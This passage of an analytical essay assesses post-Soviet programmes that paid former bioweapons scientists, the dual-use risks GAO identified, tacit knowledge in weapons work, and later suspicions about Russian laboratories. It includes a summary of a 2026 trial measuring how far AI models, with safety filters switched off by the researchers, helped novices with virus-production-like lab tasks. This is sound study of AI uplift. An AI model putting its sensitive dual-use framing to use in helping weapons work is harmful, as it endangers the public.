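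Weiner shows that the programmes largely missed their target of permanent civilian employment, but this does not prove that scientists sold their expertise. Tucker and Vogel's claim has a similar weakness. They observed that scientists had received grants and that no mass exodus had taken place, and inferred that the grants had helped to prevent one. They also say that it is difficult to know how many scientists were involved in the brain drain.

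### Why few might have left anyway

Few of the scientists seem to have sold their expertise. The National Academies' *Swords into Market Shares* (2000) reports that few Russian weapons specialists had sold their secrets, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories to seek their fortunes. Shalkovskyi likewise concluded that the brain drain of chemical and biological weapons scientists had happened only "to a very limited degree", and that the American programmes appeared to be effective. But we don't know what the same scientists would have done without Western money, and the numbers would be just as low if they had never intended to sell their expertise.

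Scientists had many other reasons to stay. Parachini and colleagues argue that a simple model of supply and demand, in which poor scientists sell to rich buyers, leaves out the barriers and disincentives that kept the number of cases low. In 1999, a year before he credited the grants with helping to prevent an exodus, Tucker wrote that few Russians wanted to leave family and friends and live in an alien culture, even for more money.

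Loyalty and conscience probably mattered too. Ball and Gerber found that most of the scientists said they felt a strong moral responsibility for how others used their research, and put Russia's interests above their own. A majority also favoured limits on weapons researchers' right to work abroad. People tend to describe themselves generously in surveys, but they are probably less likely to invent support for restrictions on their own profession.

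According to Shalkovskyi, the Russian security service still watched weapons scientists and could stop any of them from travelling abroad. Western countries also limited immigration and had little need for more chemists and biologists. This helped keep scientists in Russia, but it also closed off the safest option for those determined to leave.

Foreign demand was weaker than the early warnings suggested, at least at first. Igor Domaradskij, a former senior scientist at Obolensk, wrote in a memoir that he was desperate for work in March 1992 and offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow. In 1993 he made a similar offer to the president of Kalmykia, a region of southern Russia, but neither replied. If a scientist that senior could not find a buyer, an ordinary fermentation technician would probably have struggled too.

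When a buyer did appear, a Western grant could not match the price. Iran reportedly offered as much as $5,000 a month, when an ISTC grant was worth $400 to $700 and the average salary at the institutes was about $100. Anyone who cared only about money would still have gone to Iran. But a grant could help people who already preferred to stay, by letting them feed a family on a scientist's income. This is probably the best argument for the programmes, and it depends on the same family ties and loyalties that would have kept many scientists in Russia without a grant.

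The timing of the grants suggests that they were not the main thing keeping weapons biologists from leaving for countries of concern, though this is only a rough test. As late as 1996, only 4 per cent of ISTC projects involved these scientists, yet as far as anyone knows, not many left between 1992 and 1996.

The grants may have mattered more after that. The rouble's collapse in August 1998 left even some senior scientists without pay, and foreign recruiting had increased by then. Western help had almost entirely missed the first crisis, but by the second, money for biology was growing quickly and about a thousand biologists had ISTC grants.

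A better test would compare the institutes that received ISTC grants with the 15 or more that had received none by 2000. If the grants worked, the institutes without them should have lost more people to Iran and similar countries than Vector or Obolensk did. There seems to be no published comparison of this kind, and making one now would be very hard because nobody at the time recorded where people went.

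## Did the programmes preserve or spread dual-use capability?

The grants probably preserved some weapons capability in Russia, but very little evidence suggests that they spread it to anyone else. A grant that dissuaded a scientist from selling weapons expertise also paid that scientist to stay in practice, usually with the same colleagues in the same laboratory. Critics worried that Russia could one day return those skills to military use. Another worry was that training, publications and commercial partnerships would spread dual-use skills to people who lacked them.

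### What the auditors thought could go wrong

In its April 2000 report, GAO identified three main risks in expanding the programmes:

1. American money could sustain the institutes that Russia would need for a new weapons programme.
2. The research could maintain or even improve the scientists' weapons skills.
3. Someone could misuse the money for offensive research.

Most of the safeguards, such as direct payment and audits, dealt with misuse. The other two risks arise even when everybody obeys the rules. A scientist could report their hours honestly, help develop a useful vaccine, and still finish the project better prepared for weapons work than someone who had spent those years working in a bank.

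The United States paid for research equipment, safer laboratories and better animal facilities as well as salaries, all of which could in theory support weapons research later. GAO also pointed out that American aid to some institutes might free up Russian money for others that Americans could not visit. This effect was probably small in 1999, because Russia was giving the aided institutes little money that it could redirect.

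GAO interviewed Alibek but identified him only by a former post. He thought that Biopreparat's leaders tolerated foreign funding because they had no money of their own for the institutes, and the grants kept the institutes intact and scientifically active until Russia could pay again. GAO was worried about that same effect.

Alibek had left Russia seven years earlier and was guessing at his former colleagues' motives. But his guess fits what an ISTC official told GAO, that Biopreparat had recently fired the director of a leading institute that received substantial American funding, even though Biopreparat no longer funded it. The dismissal is good evidence that Biopreparat still had power over the institute, but not of what Biopreparat's leaders wanted to do with that power.

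Research on dangerous pathogens carried the most risk. Several Defense Department officials and Alibek told GAO that the former Soviet scientists were at least 20 years ahead of the United States in their understanding of biological weapons. The department wanted that knowledge for defence, but projects that use what scientists learned in a weapons programme also give them a reason to remember it.

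This kind of research made up a minority of the work. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, its main American funder, provided about 24 per cent of the US money that had gone to Russian biology through the ISTC by 2012, and some of that paid for laboratory security. Other agencies also funded a few projects involving dangerous microbes, such as the smallpox research at Vector.

### The closed military institutes

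American officials tried to limit the danger. The Energy Department said it would not fund new projects that reviewers had rated high risk. The Defense Department said it would not pay for the most sensitive research unless Russia let American scientists work alongside the Russians.

But the same officials acknowledged to GAO that no safeguard covered what happened after a project ended. A scientist could then take the skills and results to one of the Defence Ministry's closed institutes, where neither the participating institutes' pledge nor the ISTC's audits applied.

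Closing this gap would have required inspections of the military sites. The United States, Britain and Russia had agreed on a system of inspections in 1992, which led to visits to some nonmilitary Russian facilities, but Russia halted the visits in 1994. Efforts to add compliance provisions to the Biological Weapons Convention had also failed. In December 1998, according to Issues in Science and Technology, American and Russian military officials met at a Russian military academy in Tambov and agreed in principle to visit each other's biodefence facilities. More than a year later, GAO reported that the United States still had no access.

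Officials were also considering what they called "graduation", in which an institute would become open and able to support itself without American money. One idea was to turn a leading weapons institute into an international research centre that would attract foreign scientists. This would have brought newcomers into the old teams, which ordinary grants left largely unchanged.

### Why the agencies went ahead

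The State, Defense and Energy Departments accepted GAO's findings but thought leaving the institutes alone would be more dangerous, because it would expose them to recruiters from countries such as Iran. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Report Highlights Downside of Helping ex-Soviet BW Centres* (2000) quotes their joint statement that "the benefits far outweigh the remaining risks." However, Floyd Spence, the Republican chair of the House committee that had helped request the audit, warned of unintended consequences for national security.

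The access the departments had gained was a good argument in their favour. By 2000, Americans had been able to enter at least parts of more than 30 of the roughly 50 nonmilitary institutes, including 15 of the 20 in Russia that the State Department considered most important. The Defense Department told Congress it had "high confidence" that institutes such as Vector and Obolensk were not doing offensive work. The Congressional Research Service found that joint research and safety projects gave American officials routine access to former weapons laboratories.

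This confidence was reasonable, because it is hard to run a secret weapons project in a building full of foreign visitors. But a visitor to Obolensk could only see what its scientists were doing at the time, not whether some of them would be working for the Defence Ministry five years later.

Some conservative members of Congress objected that joint research on dangerous diseases could help Russia keep its weapons teams intact. Anne Harrington, who coordinated scientific cooperation at the State Department, answered that Russia would continue studying those diseases anyway, and that it was better for Americans to know the scientists and steer their work.

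Harrington's argument depends on how much research Russia would have paid for without help. In 1999 it would have paid for very little, so American grants probably kept laboratories active that would otherwise have been idle. After the Russian economy recovered, the state could afford whichever teams it wanted, and stopping the grants would have weakened them much less.

### What civilian biologists do not know

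How much these risks mattered depends on which skills the grants kept in use. The table gives a rough judgement for three kinds of skill, based on the civilian work the institutes and factories did.

| Kind of skill | Where people learn it | Probable effect of civilian work |
|---|---|---|
| General biotechnology | Universities and ordinary laboratories | Kept it in use and spread it, usually on purpose |
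| Production skill | Drug, vaccine and food factories | Kept it in use at plants that stayed open |
| Weapons-specific know-how | Weapons programmes | Left most of it unused, except perhaps in research on dangerous pathogens |

These distinctions matter much only if a good biologist cannot easily become a weapons scientist. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University in Virginia, argues that the change is slow and difficult. She and a colleague interviewed former Soviet and American weapons scientists, along with technicians and managers, and she describes the results in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*.

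Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's main example is Vector. When the Soviet government set it up in the 1970s, it hired excellent virologists from Novosibirsk and put a well-known smallpox expert in charge. They still needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with teachers from another Soviet weapons facility. The American programme had no experienced teachers when it began. Its veterans told her they had needed about two decades to feel they knew enough, although the programme had recruited from leading universities.

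In Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's interviews, former weapons scientists tended at first to understate how difficult their work had been. One Russian scientist began by saying that terrorists could easily make a biological weapon. When she asked for an account of each stage, the scientist kept adding things that the terrorists would have to know, and concluded that it would not be so simple. Former American weapons scientists changed their minds in the same way. Her questions may have influenced them, but boasting does not explain why they concluded that the work was hard.

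Much of what they had learned was tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people pick up by doing a task and working beside others. Her clearest illustration comes from laser physics. During the Cold War, Soviet scientists reported such high measurements of sapphire quality that Western laboratories suspected them of making the numbers up. After the Soviet Union broke up, one of those scientists visited a British laboratory and demonstrated the method. The results depended on how the scientists greased a thread that held the sapphire. Even after the demonstration, the British team practised for about a year before it could match the Soviet results.

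Kathleen Vogel, another specialist in how weapons scientists acquire their skills, came to a similar view after studying a former Soviet production plant in Kazakhstan. In *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, she argues that making a weapon an army could use requires the accumulated experience of the people who did the work, as well as money, recipes and equipment. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, adds that even bringing together the right information and experts does not guarantee success.

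### One expert or a whole team

This argument makes a single scientist selling expertise less frightening. The National Academies describe Soviet weapons research as highly compartmentalised within and between institutes, so most experts knew only part of the process. A scientist who moved to Tehran would have left behind the colleagues who knew the other parts. In 1995 the London *Sunday Times* reported that Russian recruits had given Iran's programme a "quantum leap forward", taking it straight from basic research to production. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Vogel are right, a few recruits could not easily have done that.

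A single expert could still be valuable as a teacher. Vector took about five years to learn enough with experienced teachers, while the Americans took about 20 without them. The comparison is loose, since the Americans started decades earlier, when biology was less advanced, and the two groups may have meant different things by knowing enough. But it suggests that good instruction can save a weapons programme years. This is consistent with *Tacit Knowledge as Factor*, an article published by the CIA that uses a nuclear example, which concludes that a secret programme without tacit knowledge will probably fail more often, cost more and take longer, but is unlikely to stop altogether.

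An expert's value therefore depends heavily on who hires them. A state with competent biologists and patience could learn a lot from one experienced adviser, while a terrorist group without trained staff would struggle to use the advice.

The same argument is more worrying when applied to a revival of Russia's own programme. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley distinguishes knowledge held by one person from knowledge shared by a team. In some Soviet facilities people worked mostly alone, so a grant that kept one of them in research preserved only that person's skill. In others the important knowledge was shared. If a funder kept such a team together to research microbes the team had once studied for weapons, the team's collective ability survived too. Russia could use that ability again, or the team could move abroad together.

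Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that in the early 2000s she too thought the scientists should stay where they were. She changed her mind after studying how individual facilities worked, and now criticises the programmes for treating all facilities alike.

The American rule that senior weapons scientists should normally make up at least half of a team may have made the problem worse. It was a sensible way to avoid paying people who posed no risk, but it favoured groups of former weapons colleagues over mixed groups. Rewarding institutes for putting weapons scientists on teams with civilian biologists would have reached fewer weapons scientists per dollar but done more to break up the old groups.

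The job cuts of the 1990s weakened the teams, because the technicians who left held part of the shared knowledge. About 500 senior scientists with weapons backgrounds remained at the six institutes that GAO visited in 1999, but some of their specialised equipment was idle. Defense Department officials said that nobody had used two large test chambers at Vector for years. Skills that depended on that equipment must have faded even while the grants continued.

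How fast such skills fade is uncertain. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley tried to measure the rate and found that it depended on the working environment. She thinks a Soviet weapons scientist returning to the work after 30 years would need time to recover the practical skills but would still have an advantage over a newcomer. Nobody can therefore say how much of Biopreparat's capability would have disappeared by 2005 if the West had paid nothing.

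When the drug company at Stepnogorsk failed, most of the biotechnologists scattered, which broke up the team far more thoroughly than a grant programme would have. Kazakhstan could not easily have rebuilt a weapons programme from what remained, but nobody knew where all the scientists had gone. At Vector and Obolensk, by contrast, foreigners knew where many of the scientists were, but the core of the workforce stayed together.

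A better programme might have paid scientists to move to new subjects and work with new colleagues. In the 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley recommended fewer biodefence projects and more incentives to leave the weapons field. Such a policy would have been harder to carry out in a Siberian science town with one large employer. The Defense Department would also have lost research it wanted.

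### Did training and commerce spread the skills?

The best-documented worry about teaching involves missiles rather than biology. *Efforts to Strengthen Export Controls and Combat Illicit Trafficking and Brain Drain* (Parrish and Robinson, 2000) describes "brain drain through training", in which foreign specialists come to a post-Soviet institution to learn, instead of its staff emigrating to work abroad. In July 1998, Russia closed a programme for Iranian students at the Baltic State Technical University in St Petersburg after the United States repeatedly complained that they were learning missile technology there.

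Western sources had made similar accusations against the Bauman technical university in Moscow. Researchers from Parrish and Robinson's centre talked to its teachers in September 1999 and found that they had a weak grasp of nonproliferation. Research grants were poorly suited to this problem because they did not stop a scientist from also teaching foreign students or working for a weapons programme, and the American programmes had given little attention to technical universities. Parrish and Robinson suggested courses on nonproliferation for students and staff, which would have been cheap by comparison.

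In biology, a few reports describe attempts to acquire expertise or equipment through ordinary-looking contacts. *Issues in Science and Technology* describes foreign agents who approached former weapons scientists under cover of legitimate business. Iranian delegations usually said they wanted scientific exchanges or commercial deals. In January 1999 the Moscow newspaper *Kommersant* reported that Anatoliy Makarov, the director of a Russian plant-disease institute, had led a delegation to Tehran the year before and given the Iranians information about using plant diseases against crops. GAO reported in 2000 that the Defense Department was considering security improvements at what appears to be the same institute. Physical security would have helped protect the institute's microbes, but it would not have prevented staff from sharing their knowledge abroad.

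Equipment sales raised the same difficulty. In 1995 a Russian delegation agreed to sell Iraq a large fermentation vessel, in a deal worth millions of dollars. Iraq said it would use the vessel to make protein for animal feed, but it had earlier used a similar plant to produce biological weapons. It is not known whether Russia delivered the vessel.

None of these cases involved a company or laboratory working with the scientists through a Western programme. They show that weapons expertise could spread through trade and scientific exchange, but they are not evidence that redirection created those routes. There seems to be no published case of an ISTC commercial partner, or someone trained on an ISTC project, acquiring weapons-specific know-how and passing it on.

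The lack of cases is only moderately reassuring, because the programmes rarely followed people after a project ended. GAO also raised concerns in 1999 about dual-use research in some of the Energy Department's projects. But little weapons-specific know-how probably spread this way, because a company that sells hepatitis tests has no use for it, and a scientist who reveals it to a Western partner risks losing the grant.

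The programmes did spread general biotechnology skills, for example through the American poultry laboratory's training of foreign scientists and the joint research in Kazakhstan. Many universities teach these skills, so the added danger was probably slight, while the benefit to disease control was easy to see.

Production skill is harder to assess. Staff at the converted plant in Berdsk kept growing microbes to make enzymes, but this did not require them to practise weapons work. Commercial work probably preserved some useful production skill in Russia without teaching many new people how to make weapons.

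### What novices can learn from a screen

The argument about tacit knowledge mostly concerns the 20th century. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, discuss Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book and ask whether its argument still holds now that scientists can edit genes much more easily. Revill and Jefferson argue that information and communications technology has already eroded parts of the barrier that tacit knowledge poses. A video, for instance, can show a hand movement that a written protocol leaves out. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is more doubtful. According to George Mason University's (2024) summary of her views, new tools, including AI, create problems that require expertise to solve.

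*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that directly tested part of this dispute. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Each participant had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to work alone on tasks that together resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI.

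Only four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks. Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 27 per cent to succeed with AI and 12 per cent without. The participants had almost unlimited written information, and some had an AI model to explain it, but this was rarely enough for them to complete the tasks.

AI appeared to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others, although chance could explain the gap. People with AI also got further through the tasks at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Across all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial was too small to settle the matter. It had only about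 a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks.

More than half of the people without AI taught themselves to grow cells. Experts had expected novices to find this difficult without a teacher, because it depends on careful handling and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. The result also counts against a strong version of the tacit-knowledge argument. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which supports Revill and Jefferson's point that some practical skill can now be learned without a teacher.

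The trial was easier than real work because participants did not have to obtain materials, equip a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project. However, eight weeks is a short time to learn the necessary skills, which made it harder. The AI models dated from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more.

The trial's participants were also complete beginners. Former Biopreparat scientists already have the practical skill these novices lacked, and might get more out of written advice or an AI model. If so, better AI could make existing expertise more valuable for a time, even while slowly making it less rare.

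### An illustration of the trade-off

A simple calculation shows how preserving skills could cancel out the benefit of redirection. The numbers are invented. Let *q* be the chance of a harmful transfer in a given period and *w* the weapons capability that the scientists still hold, with the starting level set at 1. A subscript 0 means without the programme, and 1 means with it. Let *s* be the extra risk that the programme creates by spreading skills to new people or by helping the home state to use them. The programme reduces the total risk only if:

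*q*₀*w*₀ − *q*₁*w*₁ > *s*

Suppose grants halve the chance of a transfer, from 0.02 to 0.01, but research raises capability from 1 to 1.2. If capability would have stayed at 1 without the grants, the gain is 0.02 × 1 − 0.01 × 1.2 = 0.008. The programme is worthwhile if *s* is less than 0.008.

But skills might have faded without the grants. The table keeps everything else the same and changes only how much capability would have remained.

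| Capability left without grants (*w*₀) | Risk without grants | Risk with grants | Gain before subtracting *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.020 | 0.012 | 0.008 |
| 0.8 | 0.016 | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| 0.6 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.012 | −0.002 |

If the skills would have halved without the programme, the programme does harm even when *s* is zero. It still halves the expected number of transfers, so it would look like a success in an evaluation that counted only transfers.

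The difference grows if we include possible use by the home state. Suppose there is also a 1 per cent chance that Russia revives its programme, and that the added danger is proportional to the capability the grants preserved. In the top row, the grants leave 0.2 more capability than there would have been without them, so *s* is 0.002 and the net gain falls to 0.006. In the bottom row, they leave 0.7 more, so *s* is 0.007 and the net loss is 0.009.

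The formula is crude, especially because it treats capability as one quantity. A single emigrant takes only part of what a team knows, while a government that keeps the whole team can use nearly all of it. The formula therefore probably overstates the danger from individual sales relative to Russia's own use.

Grants were probably most useful in the early 1990s, when the United States was spending almost nothing on weapons biologists. In 1992 the scientists' skills were fresh and would not have faded much in a year or two, whatever the West did. Their incomes had also just collapsed, so grants could do more to reduce the temptation to sell their expertise. By the mid-2000s, unpractised skills would have weakened, and the scientists had less need of foreign money.

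## What happened after Russia ended the cooperation?

Western visitors lost most of their access to Russia's former weapons institutes. The United States now accuses Russia of running an offensive biological weapons programme, which Russia denies. The accusations are mainly about military institutes that took no part in redirection, so they are weak evidence that Western grants paid for whatever Russia is doing today. Kazakhstan, which inherited part of the same Soviet complex, let the United States dismantle its main weapons plant and kept working with American scientists.

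### Inspectors never reached the military institutes

Yeltsin's decree of 11 April 1992 banned offensive research and ordered the closure of test sites. Later that year, according to the news site The Geopost, senior Russian diplomat Grigory Berdennikov acknowledged that offensive work had continued until March 1992, 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect. Some historians doubt that the work stopped even then. *Soviet biological weapons program*, an online encyclopaedia article, quotes a 2012 history's conclusion that the decree "was, however, not obeyed".

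In September 1992 Russia, the United States and Britain made a trilateral agreement to allow visits by foreign inspectors, starting with nonmilitary sites. Visits to military sites in all three countries would follow once the governments had settled the rules. American and British teams went to several Russian sites, and Russian teams went to American and British ones, including drug company plants. But the governments never settled the rules for military sites, and the visits ended in 1994.

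Russia has never let inspectors into the three centres of the Defence Ministry's 48th Central Research Institute, in Kirov, Yekaterinburg and Sergiyev Posad, near Moscow. Zilinskas lists all three among the Soviet military's main biological weapons facilities of the 1980s, separately from Biopreparat's institutes. Andrew Weber, who later oversaw biological defence at the Pentagon, told reporters that the three centres "remained black boxes to the outside world."

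After 1994, Westerners got inside the institutes mainly through research grants. The grants gave them access only to institutes that wanted the money, and only for as long as the Russian government tolerated it.

### Why Moscow left the science centre

President Dmitri Medvedev announced on 11 August 2010 that Russia would leave the ISTC, and in June 2011 Russia said it would do so by 2015. The announcement left the future of 342 projects uncertain for nine months, until Russia agreed to let those with approved funding finish. *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates*, a 2011 WMD Junction essay, reports that the ISTC had by then spent more than $850 million on about 76,000 scientists from all weapons fields, most of them Russian. That is about $11,000 per scientist, including equipment and overheads.

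Russian officials disliked the centre's tax-free status, and the security agencies worried that the centre exposed Russia to military and commercial espionage. This worry had some basis, because the US government had made some of the grants partly to reassure itself by getting access to the institutes.

Moscow also considered the job done. Most Soviet-era weapons scientists had died or retired, and Russia was spending more on science than in the 1990s. The ministry that coordinated Russia's part in the ISTC had become Rosatom, a state nuclear corporation, which therefore had a large say in a programme that also paid biologists. Rosatom was selling power plants abroad and found the role a burden. The Russian Academy of Sciences could have taken over, but it showed little interest and had no access to the sensitive institutes.

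Resentment at receiving aid probably mattered too. Foreign governments chose the projects, inspected timesheets and required institutes to make commitments about their conduct, while Russia had no similar rights over American laboratories. Institutes that could barely pay their staff could accept this, but a government with oil money and ambitions to be a great power again had much less reason to.

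Russian scientists strongly supported the centre, but they had lost the political influence to save it. In 1986 half the members of the Politburo had trained and worked as scientists or engineers. By 2011 many of the most powerful people in the Kremlin were veterans of the security services.

Western governments did not try hard to save the centre either. The centre's executive director, Adriaan van der Meer, guessed that there would be "no great tear shed" if it closed, though he thought perhaps there should be. Paying Russian scientists was becoming hard to justify when Russia could pay them itself. The State Department had almost stopped funding new biosecurity projects in Russia by 2012, although this must have been partly a response to Russia's decision to leave.

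The other programmes ended at about the same time. The 1992 agreement behind most American threat reduction work in Russia expired in June 2013. A narrower arrangement, mainly for nuclear security, replaced it, and Russia stopped most of that work at the end of 2014. The ISTC moved its headquarters to Astana, Kazakhstan, in 2015. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western countries cut many of the remaining scientific ties.

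### The American accusation and the Russian answer

In August 2020 the US Commerce Department restricted trade with three institutions it linked to biological weapons. In April 2021 the State Department concluded that Russia "maintains an offensive" programme and was violating the convention. *Assessing the Trajectory of Biological Research and Development in the Russian Federation* (Gronvall and Attal-Juncqua, 2023) describes both steps.

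The State Department (2025) again gave Russia a section in its annual compliance report, alongside China, North Korea and Iran. The US accusation against Russia still stood in October 2026, according to Euronews' *Death in Russian lab raises questions over plague pathogen bioweapon research* (2026). The US government has published little of the intelligence behind the accusation, so outsiders mostly have to judge it by how far they trust the analysts.

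Russia answers that its institutes work only on defence against biological threats. But in 1999, seven years after Yeltsin acknowledged the Soviet programme, Vladimir Putin denied that it had ever existed, and Russia has kept to that position. This makes Russia's account of its current work hard to believe, though it does not prove that the accusation is true.

Gronvall and Attal-Juncqua also surveyed 12 anonymous experts, then repeated the questions after showing them one another's answers. The experts were very worried about Russia's oversight of dual-use research. Putin had spoken publicly of "genetic" weapons, but none of the experts knew of any Russian research into them, and many thought the remark was propaganda. Most thought any such work would be classified and take place in military institutes, but their opinions cannot establish that a secret programme exists.

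Putin signed a new strategy for radiation, chemical and biological defence in 2016. The Dossier Center, an investigative group, reports large renovations at most of the military institutes involved, including the 48th. The renovations are consistent with either side's account, because a country that feared a biological attack would also renovate its defence laboratories.

### The laboratory on Lisy Island

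In September 2026 journalists reported on a new laboratory on a closed island in a reservoir in the Tver region, north-west of Moscow. RFE/RL's *A Secluded Russian Island May Hold Bioweapons Secrets* links the laboratory to the 48th institute. Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Zabačeno rusko ostrvo možda krije tajne biološkog oružja* reports that local people used to fish and pick berries on the reservoir's islands. The authorities restricted access after declaring the area a nature monument in 2023.

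The site began in 1938 as a base for experiments on contagious diseases of farm animals, according to Головне в Україні (2026), a Ukrainian news outlet that summarised the investigation. It was neither a Biopreparat institute nor one of the Defence Ministry's main biological centres. In 2021 it passed to Russia's Federal Medical-Biological Agency, which is formally civilian, and in 2022 it became the Center for Experimental Physiology. Job advertisements show that the centre still experiments on animals.

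The island's managers are the main reason for suspicion. The director, Vladimir Maksimov, used to head the military virology centre that became part of the 48th institute, and he worked at the institute until at least 2019. The deputy director, Vladimir Bondarev, ran the institute's Kirov branch. Milton Leitenberg, a historian of the Soviet programme, considers these appointments a strong argument that work on the island may extend that of Russia's military biologists.

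That is reasonable, but military biologists may do defensive work, and outsiders don't know what research the centre does or how dangerous a microbe its laboratories could safely handle. The claim that it develops weapons comes from Ukrainian military intelligence, which has an interest in making it while Russia is at war with Ukraine. Радио Свобода, RFE/RL's Russian service, attributes the claim to Ukraine. Euromaidan Press reports that the intelligence agency also says Putin ordered the centre's creation to ensure Russia's "defense capability and security". Russia denies that the centre develops weapons.

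### The death in Irkutsk

A few weeks later a 28-year-old laboratory technician from the Irkutsk Anti-Plague Institute in Siberia fell ill. She entered hospital in the nearby city of Shelekhov on 29 September 2026 and died two days later. Meduza's *Hospitals in Irkutsk impose quarantines* (2026) describes two rival accounts in the Russian media, one that she had pneumonic plague after a trip to Thailand and another that she had accidentally broken a test tube containing plague bacteria.

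Russia's public-health agency, Rospotrebnadzor, said the woman had died of "pneumonia of unknown cause", that her body contained no microbes connected with her work, and that there had been no accident at the institute. But several hospitals reportedly went into three-week quarantine, and the newspaper Izvestia reported that 197 people were in isolation by 2 October. The agency said none of them had symptoms. The head of the neighbouring region of Buryatia wrote that the woman had died of plague, then edited the post to say she may have. The Atlantic Council's *Five things to know about the death at Russia's anti-plague laboratory* (2026) notes the conflicting official accounts.

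Russia told the World Health Organization that there were no plague cases in the city, according to The Irish Times' *What do we know about death of anti-plague researcher in Siberia* (2026). The State Department still formally asked Moscow for details, Knox (2026) reports in *State Department requests additional information from Moscow on plague*. The United States also warned that Russia's silence ran counter to its international health obligations, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *U.S. Escalates Pressure On Russia Over Siberia Lab Death* (2026).

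People outside Russia have reason to distrust such reassurances. After anthrax escaped from the military institute in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, in 1979 and killed at least 60 people, Soviet officials blamed tainted meat for more than a decade. But an anti-plague institute has ordinary medical reasons to keep plague bacteria. If the technician did break a tube, the institute had a serious safety failure and the government hid it, which would be alarming but would not be evidence of weapons research.

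### Did Western money feed today's programme?

The sites in these stories belonged to different networks, and only some of them had much to do with the ISTC.

| Site | Background | Western research grants | Reason for present concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector and Obolensk | Biopreparat; now under the public-health agency | Many | They kept skilled teams that the state could use |
| Sergiyev Posad, Kirov and Yekaterinburg | Defence Ministry | None sought from the ISTC by 2000 | American accusations; no inspections |
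| Lisy Island | Farm-animal disease base; now under a civilian medical agency | None known; the present centre dates from 2022 | Managers from the 48th institute |
| Irkutsk | Anti-plague institute | Unclear | A death with a disputed cause |

Almost nothing supports the simplest version of the claim, that Western governments paid the institutes now under suspicion. The Defence Ministry's institutes had not applied for ISTC money when GAO reviewed the programme in 2000, and there is no public evidence that they received any later. The renovations that Dossier describes began after Russia had left the ISTC, when it could easily pay for them itself. Russia's defence budget in the mid-2010s was tens of billions of dollars a year, whereas American agencies had put $155 million into Russian biology through the ISTC by 2012, or less than $9 million a year since the first grants.

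An indirect route is harder to rule out because, as GAO had warned, no safeguard covered scientists who later moved to the military institutes. The two managers RFE/RL identified on Lisy Island came from those institutes, which is slight evidence against this route. However, the journalists were looking for military connections and would have had less reason to mention a colleague from Vector.

The scientists' age limits how much the grants could matter now. A scientist who was 35 when the Soviet programme ended would be 69 in 2026, so most of the expertise the grants preserved could reach a present-day programme only if the scientists had taught younger people. The grants may have helped some of them teach, but the military institutes had experienced teachers of their own.

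None of this vindicates the programmes. If the American accusation is correct, two decades of cooperation did not prevent Russia from keeping an offensive programme in places the cooperation never reached. The grants may also have made a revival at Vector or Obolensk less likely by exposing those institutes to foreigners. There is no good way to test this, because foreign scientists no longer visit regularly.

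### What Kazakhstan did differently

Kazakhstan inherited one main site from each of four Soviet networks. The Stepnogorsk plant, which the United States paid to dismantle, had belonged to Biopreparat. The institute at Gvardeyskiy officially came under the Agriculture Ministry, and the anti-plague institute in Almaty under the Health Ministry. The fourth site was Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea, where the Defence Ministry had tested weapons in the open air. Moscow abandoned it, and US Defense Department experts confirmed in 1995 that its infrastructure was gone, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Kazakhstan Biological Overview*.

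Kazakhstan's government was unusually open about this. In December 2004 it signed an agreement with the United States on reducing biological threats, three years before it joined the Biological Weapons Convention. Under the agreement, the United States provided $35 million to make laboratories safer, store microbes securely in central collections and remove weapons equipment. It also set aside $103 million for a reference laboratory in Almaty, which diagnoses dangerous infections, and about $5.6 million for a smaller one at Otar. The Almaty laboratory cost about five times as much as the joint research that the US Defense Department funded in Kazakhstan between 2005 and 2019.

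Even with a willing government, the partners sometimes had trouble getting into laboratories and sharing data (Yeh et al.). But these were arguments between partners who wanted the projects to continue.

Russia and Kazakhstan differed in too many ways for the comparison to show that cooperation works when a state consents to it. Kazakhstan had never run the programme, and it lost many of the best specialists. Russia kept the generals, the military institutes and most of the scientists, and its rivalry with the United States gave it a reason to keep open the option of a weapons programme. Kazakhstan wanted good relations with Washington and had already given up the nuclear weapons on its territory. The same circumstances that made a weapons programme unattractive to Kazakhstan may have led it to consent, in which case the grants changed little.

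Outsiders can be fairly confident about Kazakhstan because they have been inside its laboratories, but they are uncertain about Russia, largely because it has shut them out.

Kazakhstan took Western money for its former weapons institutes and shows no sign of having a weapons programme, so such money does not inevitably help a state to rebuild one. The comparison can't show how much the money contributed to that outcome, because that would require several states that resembled Kazakhstan in 1991 but received no help, and the Soviet programme did not leave enough suitable cases.

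### How disease laboratories became "biolabs"

By the time Russia left the ISTC, the Pentagon's biological programme had largely shifted from paying weapons scientists to building laboratories and training people to detect outbreaks, in Kazakhstan and then in many other countries. Ukrainian News notes that the United States has supported laboratories in Ukraine since 2005 under a biosafety programme.

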